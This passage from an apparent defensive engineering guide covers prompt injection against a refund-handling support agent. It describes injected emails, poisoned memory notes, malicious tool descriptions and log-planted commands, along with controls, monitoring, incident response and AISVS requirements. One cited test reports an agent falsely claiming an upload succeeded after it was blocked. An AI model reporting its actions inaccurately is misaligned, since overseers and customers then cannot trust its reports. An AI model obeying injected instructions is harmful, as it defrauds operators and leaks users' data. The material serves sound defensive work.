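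The model itself is a harder problem because, once it has read the email, any part of its output may depend on that email. The safe course is to mark everything the model produces. But every case at the shop begins with a stranger's email, so if staff had to approve every refund that depended on marked data, they would review all 33,000 a day, which would take 275 hours at 30 seconds each.

Aljumaily and colleagues also studied taint tracking combined with human approval, but only in a simulation. They assumed that the marks survive in 95% of attacks, and that a reviewer at first catches 90% of bad requests but becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. With the strictest policy engine in place, sending marked actions to this reviewer reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. When the simulated marking failed completely, harm returned to 0.69 but rose no further,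 because the policy engine still worked.

Those figures come from a simulation that used no real model or reviewer. The simulation also assumed that detectors weaken with each repeated attempt, which poorly matched the tests on real models. In those tests, marking untrusted text and screening it with a detector stopped all 156 fixed attacks on the larger model. The order in which the simulated controls failed is more useful to a designer than the exact harm scores.

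### CaMeL's planner and reader

Taint tracking becomes more precise if the model that chooses the actions never reads the email. CaMeL, a research system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. In the support assistant, it would work like this:

1. The planner receives the shop's fixed request to handle the next email, but not the email. It writes a short program: get the order number and the type of complaint, look up the order, pay a refund if the item arrived damaged, and reply.
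2. The reader receives the email and fills in the order number and the type of complaint. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks whether values from those sources may be used in that way.

A hidden instruction can make the model that reads it return a false answer, but cannot add a step to the program. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. An ordinary agent pays twice, but a program with a single payment command can pay only once. The policy still has to check who receives that payment.

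According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens. Its developers showed that some information can still leak indirectly, for example through whether the program stops with an error.

CaMeL is least suited to tasks in which the untrusted text determines what to do, such as "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". *Trident* offers a compromise in which the planner may ask the reader questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and software counts how much information the answers could carry. A yes-or-no question counts as one bit, and a choice among n options counts as log₂ n bits. Asking whether an email contains an invoice, and which of three approved suppliers sent it, counts as 1 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.6 bits. However the attacker words the email, the reader can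 return only six possible pairs of answers.

The operator sets one budget, in bits, for answers (β) and another for signals that a step succeeded or failed (σ). With everything else fixed, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. This limit is strong at a total of three bits, which allows eight courses, but weak at 20 bits, which allows over a million. It does not account for how harmful each course is, so the policy still has to restrict the actions themselves. On a new set of 45 tasks that depend on untrusted text, *Trident* completed between 54% and 74% under attack, depending on the model.

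The shop can get most of CaMeL's protection without these drawbacks. The shop's plan is nearly the same for every email, so its programmers can write the plan themselves and use a model only to read the emails.

### The Rule of Two and human approval

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for deciding when a design needs more protection. Until software can reliably detect injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

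- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only with human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The support assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders, and pays refunds. The shop could remove the second property by letting the assistant answer only from the public help articles, or the third by having it draft replies and refunds for staff.

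The shop could also argue that its policy engine is a reliable means of validation for refunds up to the order's price. That seems a fair reading, because the engine checks exact facts. The rule exists because detectors are unreliable, so a detector wouldn't qualify. But the rule is the same for an agent that can refund $9 and one that can transfer $1 million, so an operator still has to set limits on each tool.

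Human approval works only if the person approves one exact action. *Trident*'s approval screen shows every argument of the call and labels those that came from untrusted sources. Each approval covers one call, and the agent needs new approval to repeat it. *PerMIT* (2026) shows the reviewer the exact content that the agent will send, where it came from and the task it belongs to. For the cable refund, the screen should read "Refund $200.00 on an order of $9.00; amount taken from customer's email". Software should build that text from the call, because a manipulated model could write a reassuring summary.

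The usual objection to human approval is that people approve requests out of habit. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, a reviewer with no policy engine eventually approved a severe action in every attack, because the compromised model kept sending requests. Allowing only one request per task reduced this to 17% of attacks, and allowing two reduced it to 37%. The reviewers were simulated, but limiting repeated requests still makes sense because it has little downside.

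The better remedy is to ask staff for approval less often. If the refund rules settle 99% of the 33,000 daily refunds, staff have 330 to review, which takes less than three hours. There should also be fixed limits on what staff can approve. In *Trident*, a user can approve an exception to the rules for one task but not to the administrator's overall policy. Similarly, the shop's staff could approve the correct $9 refund for the cable but not $200.

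### Leaks through permitted channels

Controls that work separately can fail when an operator combines them. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied a coding agent that sometimes has to upload a status report. An attacker tries to make the agent include a secret in the upload or change a protected file. The table shows results from the larger of their two main experiments.

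| Controls | Attacks that caused harm, of 36 | Harmless tasks completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Rules on proposed actions, including where uploads go | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox with no network access | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with approved uploads sent from outside the sandbox | 4 | 24 |
| The same, plus a search for copied secrets | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox stopped all the observed harm, but it also stopped every harmless task that needed an upload. Sending approved uploads from outside the sandbox restored those tasks but let data leak again, because the rule checked where the data was going and not what it contained. As Singh and Srinivasa write, "destination authorization is not payload authorization". The search for copied secrets helped, but it matched only complete lines from the file that held them, so it missed a secret that the agent sent in full without its label.

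A follow-up test allowed only one fixed public message to leave. This rule blocked both attacks but also rejected both legitimate uploads, because the line break was written differently. Once the rule accepted these variations, both uploads succeeded and both attacks still failed. These were very small tests on one open-weight model, but the operator of any service that sends data out should define what may leave as narrowly as the task allows, and test the rule on harmless messages too.

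In the follow-up, the agent also claimed that the upload had succeeded each time the strict rule refused it. The shop's assistant could likewise tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the policy engine had refused it, so the service should take the refund amount in the reply from the payment record, not from the model.

Third-party tools are another permitted channel through which data can leak. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack in which a tool supplier hides an instruction in its tool's description, which the model reads before it starts work. The agent completes the user's task, then makes one extra call that sends the user's request and the results to the supplier. Across 18 working combinations of model and tool server, the agent made this call in 63% to 100% of runs. In 16 of those combinations, the share of tasks completed changed by less than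 seven percentage points, so a user might notice nothing wrong.

Three defences barely reduced the attack's success rate. With GPT-4o and tools for the code-hosting site GitHub, the attack succeeded 63% of the time without a defence, 60% when the prompt repeated the user's instructions, 55% when a model screened the tool descriptions, and 60% with a defence that planned the tool calls in advance. A separate detector flagged 91% of the malicious descriptions but also 86% of the harmless ones, because ordinary descriptions also contain instructions on when to use a tool.

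The weak result for planning is also a concern for CaMeL, because a planner that never reads emails still reads tool descriptions, and a hostile description could influence the plan. Hu and colleagues recommend that the software running the agent require separate permission for extra calls and for moving data between suppliers, but they did not test this. An operator can reduce the risk by connecting only tools it has reviewed and reviewing them again whenever a description changes.

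### Harm without a tool call

A policy engine can refuse a payment, but it can't check whether a sentence is true. A manipulated assistant could tell a customer that a recalled kettle is safe, using only the tool that sends replies. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not address attacks that affect only the agent's text.

Decisions about people have the same weakness. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgment integrity" for the requirement that a decision depend only on the relevant content of the material. A hidden line in a CV violates this requirement if it raises the candidate's score. The recruiter's system then records the score as usual and makes only the tool calls it should. CaMeL's split doesn't prevent this, because the reader has to judge the CV and the hidden line is part of it.

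Operators can reduce such harm by giving the model less to decide. The shop can use fixed text for safety warnings and refund terms. The recruiter can have the model find the passages about each requirement and let a person judge them. The credit assistant's model could copy the income figure from a payslip, and ordinary code could compare it with the bank's records. A false figure could still get through, but somebody could check it against a document much more easily than they could check a score the model produced from the whole application.

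## Monitoring, alerts and incident response

Some manipulated replies and refunds will get past the policy engine, so the shop has to find them afterwards in its logs. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends "regular monitoring and auditing of model-interface interactions" to detect suspicious activity. Before engineers can build this, somebody has to decide which data to examine, what threshold triggers an alert and what happens after an alert.

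### Five alert rules

The thresholds below are starting points for the support assistant, not industry standards.

| Alert | Data | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of detector hits | Detector score, user and time of each email | Three flagged emails from one account in 24 hours | The service switches off refunds for the account, and staff read the emails |
| Unusual refund rate | Order, product and outcome of each refund | 12 refunds on one product in an hour, or 80 in a day | The service holds further refunds on that product for staff |
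| Unexpected tool call after untrusted text | The trace, with each tool call and text source in order | One call outside the normal sequence | The service pauses the case before the call runs |
| Jump in token use | Token counts and model requests for each email | 100,000 tokens or ten model requests | The service stops work on the email and sends it to staff |
| Marker string in output | Replies and tool arguments | One appearance | The service blocks the output and alerts an engineer |

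The third and fifth rules have to run inline to stop the call or the reply, but the others can run on the logs every minute. Only the first rule depends on recognising hostile text. Microsoft also looks for unusual behaviour by users and applications, because some attacks get past prompt filters.

The first rule should count only new text. Customers' replies usually quote earlier messages, so one wrongly flagged phrase could otherwise count three times. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts. OWASP suggests grouping very similar inputs within a period, even if unrelated requests come between them. The shop could also group accounts that share a payment card or delivery address.

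The third rule should fire only on departures from the shop's usual sequence of operations, such as a second refund or a search for another customer's order. OWASP lists sensitive operations after external retrieval as a sign of attack, but every case at the shop begins with a stranger's email, so a literal version would fire on all 33,000 daily refunds. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services*, the alert catalogue for its cloud security product, gives anomalous tool calls a low severity, but the shop should set the severity according to what the tool can do.

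An ordinary email takes three model requests of about 8,000 tokens each, so 100,000 tokens is roughly four times the normal total. The excess may come from a loop or a "wallet attack", Microsoft's term for deliberately running up the operator's bill. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests also counting the tool calls each prompt causes.

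A marker string, often called a canary, is a random string with no other use. If the shop puts one in its system prompt and it appears in a reply, the model has revealed part of its instructions. Using a new string for each prompt version shows which version leaked. A second marker, in a fictitious customer's record, can reveal when data from one case appears in another. Alerting on these markers should cause almost no false alarms, but it misses leaks that the model paraphrases or encodes.

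### Baselines

A baseline is a measurement of normal activity that software uses to judge what is unusual. Suppose the shop's 33,000 daily refunds are spread equally across 700 products, so each product averages about two an hour. If refunds occur independently, the chance of eight or more for one product in an hour is about 0.11%. But the shop checks every product every hour, which is 16,800 checks a day, so a threshold of eight would cause about 18 false alarms daily, while a threshold of 12 would cause about one every six weeks.

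The higher threshold allows more theft. An attacker who kept the hourly total at 11 could collect more than 200 false refunds a day on one product. The daily average is 48, so the daily threshold of 80 limits false refunds to about 30 a day. It adds roughly one false alarm every three months.

A shop's legitimate refunds can cluster, for example when a factory ships a bad batch or in the morning, when customers write more. The shop should therefore calculate its alert thresholds from its own records, with separate baselines for different hours and seasons.

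A new service has no history from which to calculate a baseline. Microsoft's alert for unusual sensitive data in replies does not fire for a period on new services, so an operator that relied on it would have no such protection at launch. Fixed limits can cover that period. If an attack grows slowly, the baseline can shift to include it, so Zhang and colleagues recommend also comparing current inputs with a fixed, trusted reference. A new model version may change token use overnight, so the shop should recalculate its token-use baseline after each model change.

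### Conversations in which no single message looks hostile

Suppose a customer sends the assistant four emails, first asking whether the shop ever refunds without a photo, then mentioning that a colleague made an exception last month, then asking the assistant to summarise "what we agreed", and finally asking it to proceed. A detector that scores each email separately may flag none of them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, check the order of events instead. Their software converts each exchange into facts from a list of 15, such as whether the user has set a harmful goal or the assistant has given detailed steps. It then applies ten rules, four about single exchanges and six about adjacent ones. A rule can take this form:

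F(p ∧ X q)

F means "at some point" and X means "in the next exchange", so the rule matches if p is true in one exchange and q in the next. For the shop, p could be "the customer claims an approval that no record contains" and q could be "the assistant promises a refund without a photo".

Every SpecGuard rule requires evidence from the assistant's reply, so a hostile request that the assistant refuses does not raise an alarm. Each alarm lists the rule, the exchanges and the text that matched. Operators can use the same rules to hold back a reply before the customer receives it or to search stored conversations.

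Li and colleagues report that SpecGuard detects attacks better than the open-source guard models they compared it with, while limiting false positives. They designed it to detect attempts to obtain harmful content, so the shop would have to write its own facts and rules. The logic is exact, but software must first extract the facts from ordinary language, and any extraction error carries through to the verdict.

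Zhang and colleagues describe a simpler method, which is to score each message for safety and watch for a falling trend. That would probably miss the four emails above if they all scored the same.

Either method needs to check more than the customer's messages, because tool outputs and retrieved passages can also contribute to a gradual attack (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, 2026). At the shop, a help article or an old order note could contain the false approval that the customer then mentions.

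### Sampling for human review

Alert rules find only what their authors anticipated, so staff should also review some cases that caused no alert. Random sampling is good for estimating how often something goes wrong but poor at finding rare attacks. If 100 of the 33,000 daily refunds were fraudulent, a random sample of 300 would have about a 60% chance of including at least one. If reviewers found none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 330 refunds a day.

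The shop could split its daily review of 300 refunds, choosing 100 at random and 200 from riskier groups, such as new accounts and refunds close to the limit. The random sample would provide an unbiased estimate of the fraud rate over time. The shop must report the two results separately, because combining them would overstate the overall fraud rate.

### The case for monitoring the whole application

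Zhang and colleagues argue in a February 2026 paper that operators should expect some attacks to succeed and should monitor the whole application, not only the model. They divide a typical application into eight stages and list signals for 14 kinds of threat, following a taxonomy from a forthcoming technical reference in Singapore. The middle column applies the stages to the support assistant.

| Stage | In the support assistant | A signal to monitor |
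|---|---|---|
| 1. The user's prompt arrives | A customer's email | Invisible characters, or many similar messages |
| 2. The software asks which tools are available | Search, order and refund tools | Unexpected fields or instructions in the answer |
| 3. The model receives the prompt, with material from documents and memory | The email, help articles and stored notes | Unusual changes to documents or memory |
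| 4. The model plans its next step | A proposed refund | Repeated plans, or a rising number of steps |
| 5. The software runs tools | The payment | Unusual arguments, or many calls for one prompt |
| 6. The software assembles the final prompt | The payment system's answer joins the context | Untrusted text placed last, where models tend to give it more weight |
| 7. The model writes its response | The draft reply | Personal data in the text |
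| 8. The user receives it | The email to the customer | An action without the required approval |

The argument for monitoring is strongest for attacks that spread over several stages. An email on Monday could make the assistant save a false note, and when the assistant handles another email on Tuesday, that note could cause it to issue a refund for somebody else. A filter on Tuesday's email would find nothing, but records of the memory and the payment would connect the two events. Zhang and colleagues add that testing before release covers only the attacks that testers imagine, and that filters check inputs, outputs or short sequences rather than the whole application.

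The paper's evidence consists of invented examples and citations to other research. It reports no experiment that measures how many attacks its signals catch, how many false alarms they cause or what they cost. It is a useful checklist of places to monitor, but it gives no basis for choosing among dozens of signals. Turning them all on would probably overwhelm an operator's staff.

Some of the signals are also unavailable to an operator that rents its model. One compares the model's internal states from turn to turn, and most suppliers don't expose those states. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask cloud providers to offer more access. Their claim that monitoring matters more than improving the model is harder to accept without evidence. Monitoring also can't replace preventive controls.

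### Sending alerts to the security team

Many companies already have a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects records from their networks, servers and user accounts and searches them for attacks. A SIEM alone won't recognise a manipulated assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that when an attacker makes a chatbot reveal another user's data, the network records it as an ordinary successful request.

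The shop should therefore send its own alerts to the SIEM, with the user, trace and service identifiers. Microsoft, for example, sends its AI alerts to the same portal as its other security alerts. Analysts can then connect related events. Failed logins to a staff account, an edit to a help article by that account and a rise in refunds might each look minor to a different team, but together they suggest that someone has stolen the account and changed the refund advice.

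An alert should contain enough information for someone to act on it. OWASP's list of alert contents includes a unique identifier, the time, the suspected threat, its source and severity, and the context of the request and response. OWASP also recommends attaching suggested next steps. The full conversation can stay in the restricted store, with a pointer in the alert.

### When a model reads the logs

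Security teams increasingly use language models to summarise logs and investigate faults. But the logs contain text from customers, so hidden instructions in that text can also reach the model that reads them. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found that most of the models tested as debugging agents sometimes ran commands that an attacker had planted in cloud logs.

Shah recommends giving such an agent read-only tools, requiring a person's approval before it changes anything, and checking each proposed command with a policy engine. The engine could allow read-only commands automatically, send changes for approval and block the most dangerous commands.

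Even if the model that reads the shop's logs has read-only access, a note could mislead it into describing a fraudulent refund as a routine test. The model should therefore be able to raise an alert's priority but never lower it or close the alert. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry group's guide, also advises considering an isolated environment for AI tools that examine evidence.

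### An incident from first email to regression test

Suppose the shop has given the assistant a shared notebook to record recurring faults for later cases. Refunds over $100 require a photo of the damage, but this rule appears only in the system prompt. The policy engine checks the price and the order, not the photo.

An attacker emails about $180 headphones and hides a note in the text. The assistant pays the refund without a photo and writes in the notebook that a supervisor has suspended the photo rule for audio products. The attacker then sends ordinary complaints from other accounts that have bought the same headphones, and these emails contain no hostile text for a detector to find.

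The last two columns show which log field each step depends on.

| Time | Event | Field needed | If the field is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | The injected email triggers a $180 refund and a false note | Refund outcome | The log can't distinguish a paid refund from a refused one |
| 10:40 | An alert fires at the twelfth headphone refund in an hour | Order number in the tool arguments | Software can't count refunds by product |
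| 10:46 | An engineer disables the refund tool, and new refunds wait for staff | Service and tool name | The engineer doesn't know which service to stop |
| 11:05 | An investigator reconstructs one refund and finds the note in its context | Trace identifier | The model requests, note and payment remain unconnected |
| 11:20 | The investigator traces the note to the 09:12 email | Source and writer of each memory entry | The note looks like a genuine instruction from a supervisor |
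| 11:40 | A search finds 19 other cases that used the note | Identifiers of the memory entries each case read | Staff must check about 2,150 refunds, which takes 18 hours at 30 seconds each |
| 12:15 | Staff copy the notebook, then remove the false note and anything derived from it | Time and version of each memory entry | Staff must erase the whole notebook |
| Next day | Engineers add a regression test | Model version, prompt version and stored text | Engineers can't rebuild what the model received |

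Of the 19 cases, 11 came from accounts linked to the attacker and eight from genuine customers who should have sent photos. Including the first refund, the attacker took $2,160. The earlier example record of a model request had no fields for memory, so the shop would have to add them before giving the assistant a notebook.

The engineer disables the refund tool by revoking its payment credential, because adding "pay no more refunds" to the prompt would work only if the manipulated model followed it. OWASP similarly advises that containment should not rely on the agent's cooperation.

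The Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying evidence before containing an attack. That order makes sense for the notebook, because cleaning it destroys evidence, but less so for the refund tool, since disabling it destroys no evidence and waiting costs money.

The regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned, needs two parts. The first replays the email and the false note to the model. A single pass proves little because, as Microsoft points out, the same prompt may produce a different result tomorrow. Even 100 passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. The second part sends the policy engine a $180 refund request without a photo and passes only if the engine refuses it. Engineers must first move the photo rule into the policy engine, which is the real repair. The shop should also have staff approve new notebook entries before other cases can use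 them.

### A runbook for the next incident

A runbook is a written procedure for staff to follow during an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for prompt injection begins with where the hostile text entered. If it came from a user, staff suspend the session. If it came from a retrieved document, they remove or recheck the document. If somebody altered the agent's own configuration, they take the agent offline. The shop's runbook could follow this order:

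1. Disable the affected tool or credential, and leave harmless functions running.
2. Suspend automatic deletion of the relevant logs, and copy the memory and settings.
3. Reconstruct one case, then search for others with the same source, document or memory entry.
4. Correct the payments and contact affected customers.
5. Remove the hostile text, repair the control that failed and run the regression test.
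6. Restore the tool gradually, with lower alert thresholds for the first few days.

The incident response plan should name the person who decides whether an incident is a personal data breach, because several laws set strict deadlines for reporting one.

The engineer on duty needs authority to take the first step without asking a manager. The assistant handled about 1,400 emails in the six minutes between the alert and the engineer's action. A rule that holds refunds automatically would be faster, and a false alarm would mean a short delay for customers who bought one product.

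Staff should practise the procedure. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter and technical drills that measure response times. Microsoft offers a workshop in which staff trigger three harmless alerts and investigate them. The shop could send a test email containing a harmless instruction and record how long staff take to find its trace.

### Alert fatigue, staffing and private conversations

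False alarms can overwhelm staff, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed. The shop can reduce their number by combining alerts from the same case and reviewing each rule monthly. If none of a rule's last 200 alerts led to action, the shop should tighten or remove the rule, unless it guards against a rare but very expensive event.

Blocked and unblocked attacks also need different treatment, but Microsoft's catalogue rates attempts to override the system prompt as medium severity whether its filter blocked them or only detected them. The shop could put the blocked attempts in a daily summary and have someone investigate the others promptly, because those reached the model.

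Even forty alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy one person for most of a working day. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each might cover 35. A smaller operator can hold suspicious actions automatically overnight and review them in the morning. It should not offer instant refunds at night if nobody is available to stop them.

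Reviewers also need to see some of customers' messages, but rarely all of them. According to Appel, who writes about Microsoft's security products, alerts in the company's cloud security product show the suspicious part of a prompt rather than the full history. This is a good default when an attack is contained in one message. If an attack develops over four emails, the reviewer can request the other messages from the restricted store.

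Random samples need stricter limits, because nearly all the customers in them have done nothing suspicious. Before review, the shop can remove names, addresses and other details the reviewer doesn't need, such as an account of an injury. It should also monitor the reviewers. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for repeated searches of particular users' logs, since an employee who looks up the same customer every week may be checking on an ex-partner rather than investigating fraud.

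## Writing requirements that engineers can implement

Engineers usually learn about these controls from a sentence in a contract or company policy. A common one is "The service shall be protected against prompt injection," which nobody can implement or test.

In the example of the $9 cable, the model followed the hidden note and proposed $200, but the policy engine refused. Testers could disagree about whether this injection succeeded, because the model departed from its instructions but no money moved. The requirement also can't separate a well-defended service from a careless one, whether "protected" is read strictly or loosely. If it means that no injection ever influences the model, every service fails, because no supplier has an immune model. If it means only that some protection exists, any service can pass by adding one line to the system prompt.

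The sentence also leaves out who has to act. The model supplier can train the model. The platform team, which runs the shop's shared gateway and logs, can install a detector. The service team, which writes the assistant's own code, can check refunds. Each could reasonably assume the job belongs to one of the others.

Published lists contain similar sentences. RAND's *Operate*, a table of controls from an American research organisation, tells companies that build models into external products to "enforce strict context adherence and ignore core instruction modifications". Engineers can't make a model do that reliably, which is why prompt injection is still a problem.

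### The parts of a usable requirement

A usable requirement has eight parts. The last column applies them to the shop's photo rule, which failed in the headphone incident because it existed only in the system prompt.

| Part | Question | Photo rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which service and actions does it cover? | Every refund that the production assistant proposes |
| Trigger | What event makes it apply? | The refund would take the total refunded on an order above $100 |
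| Required behaviour | Which component must do what? | The policy engine refuses the refund unless the case contains a photo |
| Measurable limit | How much, how often or how fast? | No payments without a photo, and refused cases reach staff within one minute |
| Failure behaviour | What happens if the control breaks? | If the photo store doesn't answer within two seconds, the refund waits for staff |
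| Owner | Who builds and maintains it? | The service team |
| Evidence | What shows that it works? | The rule, its version and the decision in each refund's log record |
| Exception route | Who may suspend it, and for how long? | The head of customer service, for one product and at most 14 days |

Like the refund policy, the trigger uses a running total, so two refunds of $90 still activate it. The requirement is only that a photo exists, because ordinary code can't check that it shows broken headphones. If the shop wants somebody to look at each photo, it has to include that in the requirement and pay for the time. The exception route covers cases such as a manufacturer's recall, when asking every customer for a photo would be pointless.

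A short requirement can still be precise. GovTech Singapore's *Logging and Monitoring*, part of a catalogue for government systems, gives each control a statement, recommendations and the risk it addresses. The first statement requires agencies to store logs in a different system or component from the one under audit. An engineer can build that, and an auditor can check it by finding out where the logs go. But nobody can test the recommendation to send logs there "as soon as possible" until it sets a limit in seconds.

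### MUST, SHOULD and "when"

Technical standards usually give a few words fixed meanings. MUST, or "shall", marks an obligation that a service has to meet to comply. SHOULD marks something a service has to do unless its owner has a good reason not to and has weighed the consequences. A contract should define both words, because in ordinary English "should" can mean anything from an order to a suggestion.

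The shop might write that the service MUST screen the text of every email and SHOULD screen attached photos, since some detectors that work well on text do badly on pictures. A team could then leave out the photos if it gave the auditor a written reason, but it would have to fix any failure to screen the text.

The pattern "When X happens, the system shall do Y" makes the author name an event, a component and an action. In that form, the photo rule reads:

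> When the assistant proposes a refund that would take the total refunded on an order above $100, the policy engine MUST refuse it unless the case contains a photo. If the policy engine cannot check for a photo within two seconds, it MUST hold the refund for staff.

A badly chosen trigger can make a conditional requirement worthless. FINOS publishes two requirements that apply to generative AI services at every level of data sensitivity. Under the first, the service MUST validate untrusted input, such as user queries, retrieved documents and tool output, before passing it to a model. Under the second, the service MUST block or sanitise the input if that validation detects a malicious pattern such as prompt injection. A service whose detector never detected anything would satisfy the second requirement, because the trigger would never occur.

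A tester must therefore be able to create the trigger without relying on the control under test. "When an email from the test set contains an injection" works as a trigger because somebody labelled those emails beforehand. The shop would also change the required behaviour so that flagged complaints reach staff instead of disappearing.

### One control in four documents

Operators can start from several published catalogues of controls, but these differ widely in how much they leave the operator to decide. Most of them cover monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, so that control can be used to compare them.

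RAND gives each control one line, with the threats it counters and a reason. HITRUST adds instructions for the assessor. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which has 18 domains. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) explains how companies that build applications on models should apply the matrix, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* covers what auditors should check. For OWASP's AISVS, the table uses the March 2026 draft of the logging chapter, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*.

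| Source | Wording or content | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | "Continuously monitor for unusual inputs or outputs indicating security issues during model operation" | Monitoring is continuous | What counts as unusual, and what happens next |
| HITRUST | Monitor inputs and outputs at least monthly for signs of attack, and to ensure that filters work as expected | A minimum frequency, and two purposes | Which signs matter, and how fast anyone must respond |
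| Cloud Security Alliance | Check that the company has documented the cloud platform's logging and uses it in policy | What an auditor looks for | What the logs contain, and whether anyone reads them |
| AISVS, March draft | Track tokens per user and session, and alert "when consumption exceeds defined thresholds" | The data, the unit and the trigger | The thresholds and the response |

The AISVS wording is the narrowest and comes closest to something an engineer can build. The draft has ten requirements on detecting abuse, while RAND has one line. The Alliance's entry comes from the matrix's control on audit policies, so it covers documents more than traffic. An operator that adopts the matrix also has to work through its separate logging and monitoring domain.

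HITRUST's monthly minimum is easy to audit but far too slow for the support assistant. In the headphone incident, the engineer disabled refunds about an hour and a half after the first hostile email. A shop that reviewed its traffic once a month could have let the fraud run for weeks and still complied. The second half of the requirement, checking that the filters still work, is more valuable because an operator doing so would notice a detector that had been timing out and letting emails through. OWASP suggests watching for a malfunctioning model, a high frequency of requests, and suspicious outputs or series of inputs.

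HITRUST's assessors score each requirement on five aspects: policy, procedure, implementation, measurement and management. To score implementation, they test a sample where possible. For measurement of this control, the suggested example is whether the organisation performs the monitoring, which only restates the requirement. Another HITRUST requirement covers encoding a model's text output so that other programs don't run it as code, and its suggested measure is the percentage of output encoded. A comparable measure for monitoring would be the share of requests that the alert rules examined, or the time between a planted test attack and the first alert.

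### What AISVS contains

AISVS follows the pattern of an older OWASP standard that developers use to check the security of web applications. OWASP describes AISVS as a catalogue of testable requirements for anyone who designs, builds, tests or buys AI systems. It does not cover governance, risk assessment methods or product recommendations.

Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. The chapters most relevant to the support assistant cover input validation, access control, model output, agents, and logging and monitoring. Others cover training data, the model's supply chain and the security of MCP connections. A 60-page companion wiki describes the threat behind each requirement, ways to verify it, and known gaps in the available tools.

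Every requirement begins with "Verify that", which the draft's *Preface* explains as a way to emphasise testability. One requirement in the chapter on agents reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." This wording addresses the person doing the checking, so an engineer has to work out that they need to build software that replaces the agent's credentials at set times.

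Each requirement also has a level:

- Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools.
- Level 2 is for production systems, especially those that deal with customers, handle personal data or make consequential decisions.
- Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical systems and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks.

OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2, which is the natural choice for the shop. But the shop should also read the Level 3 requirements, because the March draft puts detection of attacks that develop over several messages at that level. A shop that stopped at Level 2 would not be required to detect the customer who built up a false approval over four emails.

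The project gathered its logging requirements into one chapter in June 2026 because, as RicoKomenda explained, implementers had struggled to find and assess them across seven chapters. Five of the dozen requirements that moved went into a new section on the history of training data and models. The team that runs the logs can now work from one chapter, but a developer who reads only the chapter on agents will no longer find the requirement to record an agent's identity, permissions and actions.

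The move also changed numbers outside the logging chapter. Requirement 9.4.3 covered tamper-evident audit logs in *付録 D* (Appendix D), the March draft's inventory of controls, but in version 1.0 it covers rotating agents' credentials. The full form, v1.0-C9.4.3, is unambiguous because OWASP locks the text of each version on release and makes later changes in a separate copy.

Consultants recommend using the standard early. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) reports that sending AISVS questions to development teams before or during construction led to fewer redesigns. The company does this work for clients and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. For example, leaving the bank account out of the refund function takes no effort before launch, while removing it later means changing every program that uses the function.

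In September 2026, OWASP released an Agent Control Standard for securing AI agents, so a customer's contract may soon cite both that standard and AISVS.

### The missing numbers

In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article from the assurance company LRQA for security managers, Beard reports that version 1.0 of the standard requires services to screen MCP tool responses for indirect injection before they enter the model's context. The March inventory also lists an injection detection ruleset or service. Neither gives a minimum share of attacks to catch or a maximum share of harmless text to flag, so Beard's conclusion that "AI security is becoming measurable" is too generous for prompt injection.

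The omission matters because some detectors that Liu tested caught most of the attacks in AgentDojo, while others caught almost none. An operator using any of them could truthfully answer that it screens tool responses. The requirement on credentials has the same weakness, since replacing them every ten years would also follow "a defined schedule".

Putting a number in the standard, such as 95% of the attacks in a named collection, would probably make things worse, because every vendor would have a commercial reason to train on that collection. PIGuard's training data included inputs from the BIPIA collection, and its high score there did not carry over to AgentDojo.

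A fixed number would also become outdated, because a stronger attacker can break many more scenarios against the same model, as the agent-swarm study showed. A service would still have its earlier pass on file after losing the protection that the test had measured. A single number would not suit both a shop that risks $9 and an employer that might reject the wrong applicant.

If nobody sets a pass threshold in advance, the operator can choose one after seeing the results. The threshold is best set in the operator's own requirement, written before the test, with limits on both missed attacks and false positives. The test should use attacks that the detector's developers have never had, with some replaced each quarter. A team could still tune its detector to a private test, but it would learn less from each attempt and gain no advantage with other customers.

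Requirements that limit outcomes are harder to game than requirements for detection. For example, if no refund may exceed the order's price, a team can comply only by blocking larger refunds.

### Controls that an API customer does not have

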